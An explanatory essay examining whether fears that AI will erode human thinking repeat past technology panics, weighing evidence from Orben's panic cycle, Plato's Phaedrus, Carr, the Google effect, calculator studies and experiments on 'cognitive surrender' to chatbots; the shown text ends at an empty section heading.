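# Is worry about AI making us think less a recurring technology panic?

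## What does it mean to call a worry a technology panic, and what would that prove?

A technology panic is a time when the general population worries intensely about a technology. The psychologist Amy Orben (2020) uses the term this way in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, and her definition leaves open whether the worry is correct. One current worry is that people who let AI do their reading, writing and reasoning will get worse at all three. A common reply is that people have complained like this ever since Socrates objected to writing. Nautilus' *AI Might Not Harm Us in the Way You Think* says chatbots have rekindled a "millennia-old panic", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said "We adapted to calculators" (quoted in Voinea, Mann and colleagues, 2026). Frankel, writing in *New Scientist*, grants that Socrates's fears now seem misplaced, but points out that he relied on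 rhetoric, whereas the researchers who worry about AI cite data.

Much of the dispute depends on what "thinking less" means. Cognitive offloading is using an external aid to reduce the mental work of a task, such as writing a shopping list or letting a phone split the restaurant bill. Deskilling is losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a tool does the work. A driver who has followed satellite navigation around the same town for ten years and still cannot find the station without it is deskilled, even if they never knew the way. The test for deskilling is how well a person does the task without the tool, because arriving on time with the navigation running doesn't show whether the driver knows the way.

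Losing a particular skill is also a smaller loss than a decline in general thinking ability. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) consider the worry that people will lose particular skills by offloading to AI well grounded, but find it less clear that basic cognitive abilities will erode. One of their reasons is that those abilities are also hard to improve. People who train on a cognitive task get better at that task but improve little at thinking in general.

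### Orben's cycle

Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, which many of them consumed "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Those who consumed more were more nervous and fearful, ate and slept worse, and had poorer health overall. Orben begins with Preston because hardly anyone now worries about children listening to radio drama, and plenty of parents would prefer it to the phone.

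Orben's account of how such worries come and go has four stages, beginning with panic creation. She draws on Stanley Cohen's 1972 description of moral panics, in which a person, group or thing comes to look like a threat to society's values, editors and other respected figures denounce it in stereotyped form, and the panic eventually disappears or sinks from view. The people worrying are seldom the ones supposedly in danger. Orben adds technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change and that society can do little to steer it. In 1935 Gruenberg, the director of the Child Study Association of America, wrote of radio that "no locks will keep this intruder out". She also remarked that year that films, cars, telephones and comic strips had alarmed parents in much the same way, so the observation that these panics recur is about ninety years old.

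In the second stage, political outsourcing, politicians win credit for standing up to an industry and then leave scientists to find the answers. Radio does not fit this stage well, since scientists played only a small part in that debate. Orben's better examples are comic books and television. Comic books helped Senator Estes Kefauver become well known in 1954, and a US task force named television as a major contributor to violence although important earlier research had found no such effect.

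The third stage is wheel reinvention. Researchers have no shared theory to build on, so they begin by asking whether the new technology harms children, treating the technology as one thing and all children as alike. They ask which children are affected, and by which content, only later. Radio researchers refined the question quickly, and a 1941 report by Herzog already considered whether a child's age made a difference. When television arrived, researchers went back to asking whether it harmed children in general. This repetition explains the reference to Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must push a boulder uphill forever and watch it roll back down.

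Orben calls the last stage "no progress; new panic". Research moves too slowly to guide policy, and by the time any harm is clear, the technology is so much a part of daily life that it is hard to change. The panic usually ends when people find something newer to worry about, and evidence did not calm the public in any of her cases.

Orben criticizes research that starts too broad and finishes too late, but she does not present this history as a record of false alarms. Her cases are mostly about what children do in their free time, and the feared harms are ill health, aggression and addiction. She mentions ancient worries about writing only in passing. She argues that each new technology shares more with its predecessors than first appears. But she also accepts, drawing on a 1998 book by Hamelink, that the past is often too different from the future to predict a new technology's effects,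 and she thinks it is "just a matter of time" until someone invents a harmful one.

Her remedy is a five-item checklist called UnITED. Researchers should study a unique use of a technology, and the mechanism by which it could matter, instead of "social media" as a whole. They should specify which individuals they are studying, and whether the claim compares different people or follows the same person over time. They should state the time frame, since an effect one minute after use and an effect a year later are separate claims. They should report the effect size and explain what it would mean in practice. Finally, they should address the direction of the effect, because a correlation alone doesn't show what caused what. Preston's study is weak on direction, since nervous children may have sought out crime dramas. The bare claim that AI makes people think less fails the first four items, as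 it doesn't specify a use, population, period or amount.

### Distrust of the new

*The Golden Age Is Behind Us* (Smiley and Fisher, 2022) examined why people keep worrying about whatever technology is new, in four studies with 2,454 adults. The cleanest is an experiment on aerogel, a real but obscure ultralight material. Half the participants read that aerogel dated from 15 years before they were born, and the other half read that it dated from 15 years after. Everyone then rated its impact on society from −3 to 3. Those who thought it was older than they were rated it a quarter of a standard deviation higher (d = 0.25), a small effect. The other three studies used real technologies, more than 60 according to Fisher's interview in Nautilus' *Why Are People Biased Against New Technology?* (2022). In those studies, participants' age when a technology appeared strongly predicted what they thought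 of it.

The aerogel result may not be reliable. *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)* (Wu, 2025) repeated the experiment with 396 people and found a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.30. That interval includes both zero and the original 0.25, so the result is consistent with either no effect or the original one. Both groups rated aerogel slightly above +1, which does not indicate panic.

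Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, surveyed 1,500 US adults in December 2019. Participants ticked which of 24 technologies and social changes they blamed for a decline in the young, and which they had grown up with. Of the participants, 73% blamed social media, 3% calculators and 2% novels. People were about nine percentage points more likely to blame something they had not grown up with, a relative increase that Protzko and Schooler put at 56%. General gloom about the young could not produce this result, because the analysis compared each person's answers with that same person's other answers.

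The 56% figure depends on a coefficient that shrinks to −0.04 once the model accounts for some items worrying nearly everybody. Protzko and Schooler describe the relationship as unchanged, but it is less than half the size. The average item troubled about 21% of respondents, so a four-point rise could not be a 56% increase. The evidence is also mostly correlational, since participants were not assigned to grow up with or without television. The survey did vary the question order experimentally, and the link was somewhat stronger among participants asked first about their own childhoods (−0.05) than among those asked in the other order (−0.03).

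The bias is probably real to some degree, and it would explain why harmless technologies alarm people. But it would not show which technologies are harmless, and Protzko and Schooler accept that a truly dangerous innovation could still appear. Fisher even sees some sense in the bias, because old things have passed a test of time that new things haven't yet faced.

### The argument from past panics

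The argument from past panics goes a step further and infers that a present worry is probably mistaken. Written out, it runs:

1. Many earlier technologies set off alarm about what they would do to people.
2. Those alarms were mistaken.
3. The alarm about AI resembles them in the ways that matter.
4. So the alarm about AI is probably mistaken too.

Grady and Castro confidently call worry about generative AI a technology panic in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, written in 2023 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. They list "declining human intelligence" among the predictions of "AI doomsayers", and place generative AI at the "rising panic" stage of a cycle that printed books, recorded sound and film already went through. In their account, fears peak, the public gets used to the technology, and the alarmists move on. They advise policymakers to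 hold off on rules aimed directly at generative AI until the hysteria passes. Bracanović (2026), in *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, makes the milder argument that at least some present concerns about AI may fade as earlier privacy scares did, beginning with the one over portable cameras, though many are legitimate.

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) apply the argument to thinking. They review writing, printing, the telephone, the internet and the calculator, and conclude that repeated failed predictions of cognitive decline should lower the prior for any new one, meaning the probability we assign it before looking at evidence about that case. But they add that this record does not prove the present worry is another false alarm, because AI may differ in kind from the earlier tools by replacing the step of inference itself.

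Premise 1 is true, but how much it proves depends a lot on who chooses the examples. In 2024 Scott Alexander discussed what he called the "coffeepocalypse" argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. It holds that people once worried about coffee and coffee turned out fine, so AI will turn out fine. He was writing about AI risk in general, not AI's effect on thinking, but the same logic applies. People worried too little about the real dangers of tobacco and leaded petrol. Someone who looks for false alarms will find them however rare they are, so another example found this way should hardly change anyone's mind. For the rule of thumb to be useful, its users would have to show that needless panics outnumber ignored dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has. He admits he liked a similar argument from his own side, based on the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissing nuclear chain reactions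 less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one.

Premise 2 is weaker than it looks. If panics end because something newer comes along, as Orben holds, then the fading of a worry doesn't show that anyone refuted it. Grady and Castro tend to treat a faded worry as a refuted one. They quote the composer John Philip Sousa, who wrote in 1906 that because of recorded music "singing will no longer be a fine accomplishment". They count this among the overblown fears because recordings did not replace live shows and live music now earns far more than it did in the 1970s. But Sousa was predicting a loss of skill, and revenue from live music doesn't measure how many people can sing.

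Some predictions also fail because people act on them. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten cited the ozone layer and the Y2K computer bug, which climate-change deniers now use as examples of false alarms by experts, although people acted on the warnings in both cases. (Another reader replied that many small businesses had done nothing about Y2K and came through anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the warnings helped.) Kallel and El Louadi come close to conceding the point when they attribute the failure of earlier predictions to "adaptive institutional and individual responses". If schools and users adapted partly because someone had raised the alarm, the good outcome is a poor reason to ignore the next alarm.

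That leaves the resemblance in premise 3. In *The Doomers Were Right*, algon33 sets out the popular version as its supporters would, listing television, coffee shops, textile machinery and Socrates together. The feared harms are illiteracy, disorder, unemployment and forgetfulness, which have little in common except that someone feared them. Protzko and Schooler's 24 items include ballroom dancing and nicotine vaporisers. A class this wide contains plenty of cases, but nearly all of them are irrelevant to whether a tool weakens thinking. Only a handful involve tools that do mental work for their users.

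### What an alarm is worth

An example with invented numbers makes the logic plainer. Take 1,000 new technologies, of which 100 do serious harm. People distrust novelty, so alarm greets 95% of the harmful ones and 90% of the harmless ones. That makes 95 justified alarms and 810 needless ones, 905 in all. Someone who knows only that a technology has caused alarm should put the chance of harm at

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.095}{0.905} \approx 10.5\%.$$

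Before the alarm it was 10%. Hearing it has changed almost nothing.

In this invented world, anyone who wanted to mock alarmists could collect 810 true stories of false alarms. The stories would show that people raise the alarm about nearly every technology, so alarm is weak evidence of harm. But they would not push the chance of harm below 10%, because a tenth of the technologies would still do damage.

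Getting below 10% requires evidence about outcomes, which is the sound part of Kallel and El Louadi's version. If the five tools they name did not harm people's thinking, they make five safe cases in a row. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate from a short run when nothing else is known, puts the chance that the next case breaks a run of *n* at 1/(*n* + 2), which here is one in seven, or about 14%. This estimate holds only if AI is a tool of the same sort and all five earlier worries were wrong.

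## Were the earlier worries about writing and search engines wrong?

Writing is the oldest of the five tools on Kallel and El Louadi's list. The usual evidence that people once worried about it is a few pages near the end of Plato's *Phaedrus*.

In those pages Socrates tells his friend Phaedrus a story about Theuth, an Egyptian god who invented letters. Theuth promises King Thamus that letters will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus answers that an inventor is too fond of his invention to judge it. He expects people who learn letters to become forgetful, because they will rely on writing instead of exercising their memories. He says Theuth has found an elixir "not of memory, but of reminding". Thamus also expects pupils to read many things without a teacher, and so to seem wise while being mostly ignorant and tiresome to be around.

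After the story, Socrates adds his own complaint. He compares a text to a painting, whose figures look alive but can't answer questions. A text gives every reader the same words, whether or not the reader can understand them, and it needs its author to defend it. Socrates prefers conversation, in which someone who knows the subject can suit the words to the listener and answer objections.

The famous warning that writing would weaken memory comes from a king in a story that Socrates tells in one of Plato's dialogues. Phaedrus, who is listening, teases Socrates for making up Egyptian tales.

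In 2026 the writer Michael Marinaccio argued that Thamus's prediction "may have been premature" but that the embrace of AI "thoroughly vindicates Plato's warning". The literary scholar Alan Jacobs replied that Plato gave no warning and made no argument on the subject. Jacobs asked why Plato wrote dialogues for us to read if he was so critical of reading and writing.

Much of the text supports Jacobs. Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates says there is "no disgrace in the mere fact of writing", only in writing badly, and later he allows a wise man to write reminders for his old age. *Plato's Prescription* (Sutherland, 2022) argues that Plato does not reject writing. On this reading, Plato's complaint is that a book, like a showy speech, can leave people with the appearance of wisdom but no understanding, and he wrote the dialogue to make readers do some of the thinking. But Jacobs goes too far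 in saying there is no argument. After the story, Socrates says that only a simpleton would think written words useful for anything except reminding people of what they already know, and Phaedrus agrees. *Socrates, Memory & The Internet* (Bluemink) treats the warning as Socrates's own, which is a fair reading of the character, and adds that we know of it only because Plato wrote it down.

Marinaccio's version has a bigger problem than who said what, because Thamus was predicting what writing would do to the people who learned it. If the harm came more than two thousand years later, and from a different invention, he was wrong about writing, whatever effect AI turns out to have.

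The passage isn't evidence of a technology panic either, at least in Orben's sense. In it, a fictional king and a philosopher express misgivings about writing, but nothing suggests that Athenians in general were worried. Sutherland notes that it is the earliest known text to discuss writing as a medium, and that earlier complaints may not have survived.

### What writing did to memory

Thamus predicts that people will forget because they will stop practising, which makes his prediction a claim about a skill. Reciting an epic from memory takes years of training, and a society with books trains few people to do it. He was very probably right about this kind of skill, although nobody measured it. The claim that literate people have worse memories in general, including for faces and conversations, is much broader.

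A fair test would compare people who can read with people who can't, but most readers learned at school, and school trains much else. In the 1970s the psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole avoided this problem by studying the Vai of Liberia, some of whom learn a local script outside school. Knowing the script made no general difference to memory. Vai who had studied the Qur'an did better on one task, memorising a list that grew by one item at a time, much as they had learned verses. Memory seems to have depended on practice, as Thamus assumed, but without the general decline he predicted. However, Vai readers lived in a society that still did most of its business by talking, so the comparison can't show what centuries of writing everything down might do.

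Other evidence on literacy is hard to find in this debate. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, write that literacy "is not generally thought to have diminished human cognition". This fairly describes general opinion, but they cite no study for it.

Nobody can now test whether writing gave Athenians an inflated sense of their own wisdom. The complaint in the *Phaedrus* that a text can't answer questions is true of every book. It is also the part of the passage that applies least to AI, because a chatbot does answer. Anyone who uses the passage to criticize chatbots has to leave that complaint out or rework it.

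### Carr and deep reading

The best-known version of the worry about the internet is Carr's (2008) essay in *The Atlantic*, *Is Google Making Us Stupid?*, which is mostly about reading. Carr wrote that he used to read for hours, but now his concentration drifted after two or three pages of a book. He borrowed the idea of deep reading from the developmental psychologist Maryanne Wolf. Deep readers read for long stretches without distraction, making their own associations and inferences. Carr argued that links and alerts keep pulling web readers away from the page, and that web companies profit from every click. He also argued that because adult brains keep changing with use, people who skim all day start to skim books too.

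Nicholas Carr's evidence in "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" was weak, and he said so. He relied on his own experience and that of his friends, a blogger who had stopped reading books, and a pathologist who could no longer read *War and Peace*. "Anecdotes alone don't prove much," he wrote, and the long-term experiments had not yet been done. His one systematic source was a University College London study of the logs of two research sites, whose visitors typically read a page or two of an article or book before moving on. Scholars may always have skimmed most of what they picked up, and the logs can't show how the same people read on paper or whether skimming on a screen makes anyone worse at reading a book.

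Carr also anticipated the comparison with earlier worries. "Maybe I'm just a worrywart," he wrote, and he told readers to be sceptical of his scepticism. He thought Socrates "wasn't wrong" about the effects of writing but was short-sighted, because he couldn't foresee how far writing would spread information and prompt new ideas. He said much the same of the Italian humanist Hieronimo Squarciafico, who feared that plentiful printed books would make men less studious.

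A critic at Gizmodo replied that these examples count against Carr because, if printing is any guide, the internet will bring its own intellectual revolution. But this confuses whether printing was worth having with whether it made some readers lazy. Printing was plainly worth having, and Squarciafico could still have been right about lazy readers.

In *Mind Over Mass Media*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) replied more carefully to critics of electronic media. He called their complaints moral panics and checked them against the record. Crime was falling to record lows when people blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. IQ scores rose through the decades of television and rock videos. Science was flourishing even though scientists were never far from their e-mail. These checks are enough to rule out a collapse, but they would miss a moderate loss in one skill, because many other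 things affect IQ scores and scientific output, and most scientists working in 2010 had learned to read on paper.

Pinker's better argument, which Cash and colleagues also use, is that practice at one thing changes little else, so watching quick cuts shouldn't make anyone think in quick cuts. But the same argument supports Carr on reading. If skill depends so closely on what people practise, those who stop reading long books should get worse at reading them, which was Carr's original complaint. Pinker even says that habits of deep reflection never came naturally and need "constant upkeep". He does reject the idea that the web remakes the brain's basic capacities, an objection that Carr partly prompted by writing about reprogrammed brains.

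In a 2026 interview with Pullen, *The algorithm isn't going to serve you this Nicholas Carr interview*, Carr said that his diagnosis had "panned out", though he thought it was probably an exaggeration to say that reading itself is disappearing. He offered no measurements. Asked which journalistic norm he hates, he named the preference for surveys and experiments over anecdotes, which differs from what he wrote in 2008.

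Nicholas Carr worries that people who rely on AI summaries will decide the originals aren't worth their time, lose the ability to engage with them, and then need the summaries more. *The Myth of Automated Learning* (2025), from his newsletter New Cartographies, argues that the real threat from AI in schools is that it discourages learning, and that cheating is the lesser problem. Students learn from the reading, weighing and arguing that go into an essay, and the finished paper is only the teacher's evidence of that work. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, King Thamus reasoned in the same way that people who relied on writing would stop practising their memory and lose it.

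### The Google effect

In 2011 the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments in *Science* on how search engines affect memory. Wegner had earlier developed the idea of transactive memory, in which people rely on one another to hold knowledge. In a couple, one partner may remember the birthdays and the other the tax deadlines, and each only has to remember who knows what. The 2011 paper proposed that people had come to rely on the internet in the same way.

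The experiment that later drew most of the scrutiny tested what comes to mind when people don't know something. Participants answered 16 easy or 16 hard trivia questions. Then, while holding a six-digit number in memory, they pressed a key to show whether each word in a series was shown in blue or red. People tend to be slower at this when a word is already on their minds. Participants slowed down on computer words such as "Google", especially after the hard questions. Sparrow and her colleagues concluded that not knowing an answer makes people think of the internet.

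The other three experiments tested memory itself by having participants type trivia statements into a computer. In the second experiment, people who expected the computer to erase the statements recalled more of them than people who expected it to save them. The third found a similar advantage for statements that participants believed had been erased. In the fourth, the computer filed each statement in a named folder, and participants remembered the folders better than the statements. Strictly speaking, the Google effect is this tendency to remember less of what we expect to be able to look up, and more about where to find it.

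The Social Sciences Replication Project, which repeated 21 experiments from *Science* and *Nature*, retested the colour-naming result on 234 people and found no significant effect. Sparrow had not supplied materials beforehand, and she later objected to the design, in which the replicators showed each word more than once, changed how participants held the number in memory, and used computer terms from 2006, when she ran the original.

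Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, ran the test again with those objections in mind. He tested 117 people in Germany and analysed the 89 who were no older than 44. After hard questions, they took 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to respond to other words, without the predicted slowdown. The data were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Yet 73% of those who answered a follow-up question said they would normally look up a hard question online, so people may well turn to Google in a way this test can't detect.

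Hesselmann also found problems in the original paper. Its supplement gives a sample of 46 participants, but the reported statistics fit 69 better, and the original authors endorsed each figure at different times. The main result compares just four words, Google and Yahoo against Target and Nike, and each participant saw each word once after the easy questions and once after the hard ones. With so few measurements, it is easy to find an effect by picking the right words.

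Neither replication repeated the experiments on recall. Margondai and colleagues nevertheless cite the recall finding "as lineage rather than evidence", because components of the paper have failed to replicate. The carelessness in one experiment is a reason to trust the others less. But the replications tested whether people think of Google after a hard question, which has little to do with whether they remember what they have saved.

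### What people remember of what they offload

Better evidence on that point comes from research on offloading in general. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) reports three experiments with 172 people in each. Participants copied layouts of everyday objects on a tablet, with 12 pictures per layout in the first experiment. They could see only the original or their copy at any one time, so they had to choose between memorising several pictures at once and looking back often. Half had to wait two seconds each time before seeing the original.

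People who could look back instantly did so 3.6 times per layout, compared with 2.3 for those who had to wait. Excluding the enforced waits, they finished in 49 seconds rather than 55 and made no more errors. On a later surprise test, they put 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 7.1 for those who had to wait. The waits might have helped by giving people time to rehearse, but a further analysis suggested that most of the difference came from how much people relied on looking back instead of remembering.

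In the second experiment, Grinschgl and colleagues used eight pictures and warned half the participants about the test. The warned participants looked back less and remembered more, but those with instant access still put only 5.2 pictures in the right place, against 6.3 for those without it. In the third experiment, some participants had to offload as much as possible, and those who knew a test was coming made up for nearly all of the resulting loss in memory. Offloading therefore tends to leave people with a poorer memory of the material, but the effect depends heavily on whether they are trying to learn it.

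These findings concern memory for particular pictures. They don't show that anyone's memory got worse, any more than forgetting a phone number stored in a contact list shows a failing mind. An hour in a laboratory could hardly be enough to show such a decline.

Gong and Yang (2024) combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants, in *Google effects on memory*, a meta-analysis of the wider literature. They describe the overall effect as moderate, but individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations. The studies also measured very different things, including teenagers' problematic internet use and reading comprehension on screen versus paper, so we can learn little about memory from the average. The meta-analysis also left out unpublished work, where null results are more likely to end up.

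One group of studies in it does bear on Thamus's concern that pupils would seem wise without being wise. These studies measured cognitive self-esteem, or people's confidence in their own intelligence and memory. Gong and Yang estimated the effect at 0.91 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 1.59. They suggest that internet users may come to believe they are good at remembering things when they are relying more and more on the internet to do it for them. The estimate is rough, but it is a modern measurement of something close to the conceit Thamus described.

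### Technology use in old age

Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 meta-analysis by Jared Benge and Michael Scullin, covering 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used more technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is hard to reconcile with predictions of "digital dementia", because heavier users might be expected to do worse if decades of offloading had worn down their general abilities.

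The link between using technology and having better cognition doesn't show that technology protects the brain, because poor cognition could easily be what stops people using it. Someone in the early stages of dementia may give up a smartphone because it has become too confusing, and will then count as a non-user with poor cognition. Wealth, education and good health also make people more likely both to own devices and to stay sharp. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have measured, but probably can't account for all of them. Gong and Yang mention a randomised trial that avoids this problem, in which older people with no internet experience learned to go online. The researchers found no cognitive benefit or harm.

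Older adults also can't show what happens to people who never acquire a skill because a tool was always there, which is half of the worry. They learned to read, remember and find their way before these tools existed. And "technology use" is so broad that measuring it could miss a loss in one skill. Margondai and colleagues also cite a smaller study in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline in it over three years. That is a correlation too, but both findings could be true, since a person's sense of direction can get worse without a broader cognitive decline.

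### Verdicts

Thamus was probably right that writing would lead people to memorise much less, but the Vai studies count against the larger claim that writing weakens memory in general. No one has tested whether writing made people think they were wiser than they were. Carr's worry about deep reading is plausible, but neither his evidence nor Pinker's properly tested it. The Google effect holds in a limited form. People do tend to remember less of what they offload, but the claim that hard questions automatically make people think of the internet failed to replicate in two attempts. There is no good evidence that search engines have damaged memory in general, and what evidence there is on older adults leans the other way.

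So neither writing nor the internet is a clear example of a false alarm. Without them, at most three of the five safe cases remain, and Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next worry is justified at one in five or more, up from one in seven.

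## Does AI take over thinking in a way that calculators did not?

Calculators are one of the three tools left on Kallel and El Louadi's list. They are closer to AI than writing or search engines are, because a calculator works out answers that nobody has written down. Unlike the older tools, they have also been studied in classroom experiments for decades.

### The fight over calculators

In April 1986 a small group of teachers demonstrated against the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics' support for pocket calculators in class, outside the Washington hotel where the council was holding its annual conference. Rothman (1986), in *Math*, quotes one of their signs: "The Button's Nothin' Till the Brain's Trained". The council still recommended using calculators at every level of school and spending the time saved on understanding and problem-solving.

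The protest's leader, John Saxon, published textbooks, so he had a commercial interest. But his view was milder than the protest signs. In 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, he accepted calculators in high school and perhaps a little earlier. He feared that younger children would treat the calculator as a "magic box" and refuse the dull practice that gives them number sense, a feel for how numbers behave. *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn't Add Up, Some Chiefs Say* (Mathis, 1988) reports that several heads of state school systems also had deep reservations about calculators in maths classes and exams.

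Supporters replied that calculators free pupils to think about method. In one fourth-grade class in Santa Ana, California, children used calculators to plan a $25 restaurant meal from real menus, including tax and tip. Their teacher thought they would have got lost in the arithmetic on paper.

The research mostly favoured the supporters. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies and found that using calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally improved pupils' pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was grade 4 (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average pupils. Aimee Ellington's 2003 review of 54 studies found gains in both calculation and problem-solving when tests allowed calculators. When pupils were tested without them, the results were mixed but showed no harm. The two reviews are not fully independent, since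 Ellington's was based on her 2000 dissertation, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, which Dessart supervised and which used Hembree's methods.

A bad result in one grade among many could be chance, although pupils in that grade were about the age Saxon was worried about. The larger limitation is that the pupils in these studies were still learning arithmetic by hand. The Santa Ana school held a weekly speed test in basic operations, with prizes. In England, pupils still take one of their three GCSE maths papers, at about 16, without a calculator. Part of adapting to calculators was therefore making pupils do some work without them. We can't tell from the reviews what would have happened to children who had a calculator from the start and never learned to do without it. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) point out in *When calculators lie* that calculators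 are now too common for anyone to run a controlled experiment on whether they caused a decline in mathematical ability.

### One problem, two tools

Suppose a chemist has 20 litres of a 30% solution and wants to raise it to 40% by adding a 60% solution. How much should the chemist add?

A student with a calculator has to see that the way in is to count the dissolved substance. The original 20 litres contain 6 litres of it, and each added litre brings another 0.6. If *x* is the number of litres added, the final mixture has a volume of 20 + *x*, and 40% of that must be the substance:

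$$6 + 0.6x = 0.4(20 + x)$$

This simplifies to 0.2*x* = 2, so *x* = 10. The student can then check that 30 litres containing 12 litres of the substance is 40%. A rougher check is that equal amounts of the two solutions would make 45%, so the answer must be less than 20 litres. A calculator helps with a multiplication or two. Some calculators will also solve the equation, but the student still has to write it.

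A student with a chatbot can paste in a question about mixtures and copy the answer, "10 litres". The student could instead ask for a hint, or write the equation and have the chatbot check it. But copying requires no understanding of mixtures, and the homework can look the same either way.

Other research suggests that calculators do leave the harder part to the user. *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students*, a literature review, covers three studies of calculators in drug-dosage tests. In one, students with calculators made fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones. In another, calculators helped slightly overall but not with the conceptual problems. The third found no significant difference. LaCour and colleagues asked 120 university students to simplify −5.25² with an on-screen calculator available. Only seven got it right, because most assumed that squaring would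 cancel the minus sign, when the minus sign applies after the squaring.

### Proposed differences in kind

The usual argument for a difference in kind is that AI supplies the reasoning itself. Margondai and colleagues argue that earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose the thought, while generative AI takes over the composing too. They call this a hypothesis with limited early support. The best objection is that people have always been able to get finished reasoning from other people. Managers have staff draft their reports, and students copied each other's homework long before chatbots. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah (2025), in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, describes a "division of cognitive labor" in which everyone depends on what others know. He cites Hilary Putnam, who could use the word "elm" without being able to tell an elm from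 a beech. So AI does differ in kind from earlier tools, but it differs much less from a clever, helpful friend, though a friend eventually tires of doing someone else's work.

AI also covers nearly every subject. A pupil who used a calculator for every sum still had to plan essays and interpret poems, and so kept practising other kinds of reasoning. Cash and colleagues take reassurance from research on training in single tasks, but giving up practice in many subjects at once might have a different effect. Schooling is a closer comparison, because it is broad and lasts for years. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each extra year of it adds between one and five IQ points. If broad practice raises general ability, losing that practice could plausibly lower it. But people don't necessarily use a tool for everything it can do. Search engines cover every subject too,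 and someone who has AI write their work emails may still think hard about everything they care about.

Another proposed difference is that AI adapts to its user. A chatbot accepts the question as the teacher wrote it, while a calculator accepts only numbers and operations, so its user has to translate the problem first, which is most of the work in the mixture problem. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2019 argument by José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold that adaptive AI brings risks that notebooks and calculators don't, including dependency and manipulation through the tool. But good teachers adapt too. Appiah remembers telling his biochemistry tutor at Cambridge that he "sort of" understood something, and the tutor pressing him until they were both sure. A chatbot can do some of that if its makers design it to and the student wants it to, so adaptiveness could help or harm.

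Finally, a calculator is right if the user presses the right keys, but a chatbot can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a correct one. Books and experts can also be fluent and wrong, and this difference may shrink as AI models become more accurate. But when a system fails less often, people get less practice at stepping in. Appiah gives the example of a pilot who spends thousands of hours supervising an autopilot and then freezes when it fails.

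### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish cognitive offloading from what they call cognitive surrender. People who offload, in their sense, hand over part of a task but keep reasoning about it. People who surrender adopt the AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. A student who writes the mixture equation and has a chatbot solve it is offloading, and a student who copies the answer is surrendering. (In the broader sense of offloading, surrender is an extreme case of it.)

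Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants in all, used seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Participants with access to AI could consult a chatbot built into the survey as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation.

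In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people without AI got 45.8% of the questions right. People with AI got 71.0% right when the chatbot was accurate, 25 percentage points higher. When it was faulty, they got 31.5% right, 14 points lower than people without AI (Shaw and Nave's abstract gives 15). People with AI were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

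When participants consulted the faulty chatbot, they followed it about 80% of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because the chatbot gave the answer that people tend to reach by themselves, and more than half of the unaided answers were wrong too. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better guide. Participants consulted the chatbot on 53% of the questions where it was faulty. If those consultations caused the whole fall, then on balance about 27% of them (14.3 ÷ 0.528) turned a right answer into a wrong one, which is still a large share.

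In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. Without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, it cut accuracy from 80% to 71% when the chatbot was right and from 20% to 12% when the chatbot was wrong. People with accurate AI therefore did much better under the time limit than people without AI did when they had more time.

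In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether it was right. When the chatbot was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for everyone else. Among participants who used the chatbot more often, accuracy on these questions was 41% with the incentives and feedback and 27% without them. But participants who had the incentives and feedback and answered without AI were right 64% of the time, so these measures reduced surrender but did not eliminate it.

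The improvement suggests that many people could have caught the errors but hadn't been looking for them. However, the feedback also taught participants that this chatbot was often wrong, so they may have become more distrustful without thinking harder. The experiments recorded answers, which can't fully show how people reached them. Someone who studied the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing looks much the same in the data as someone who copied it.

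Shaw and Nave concede that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a system that is usually better can be the best policy. They also deliberately made the chatbot err far more often than a current model would on questions like these. The experiments therefore show what happens when AI is wrong, but don't measure how often it is wrong.

### The rigged calculator

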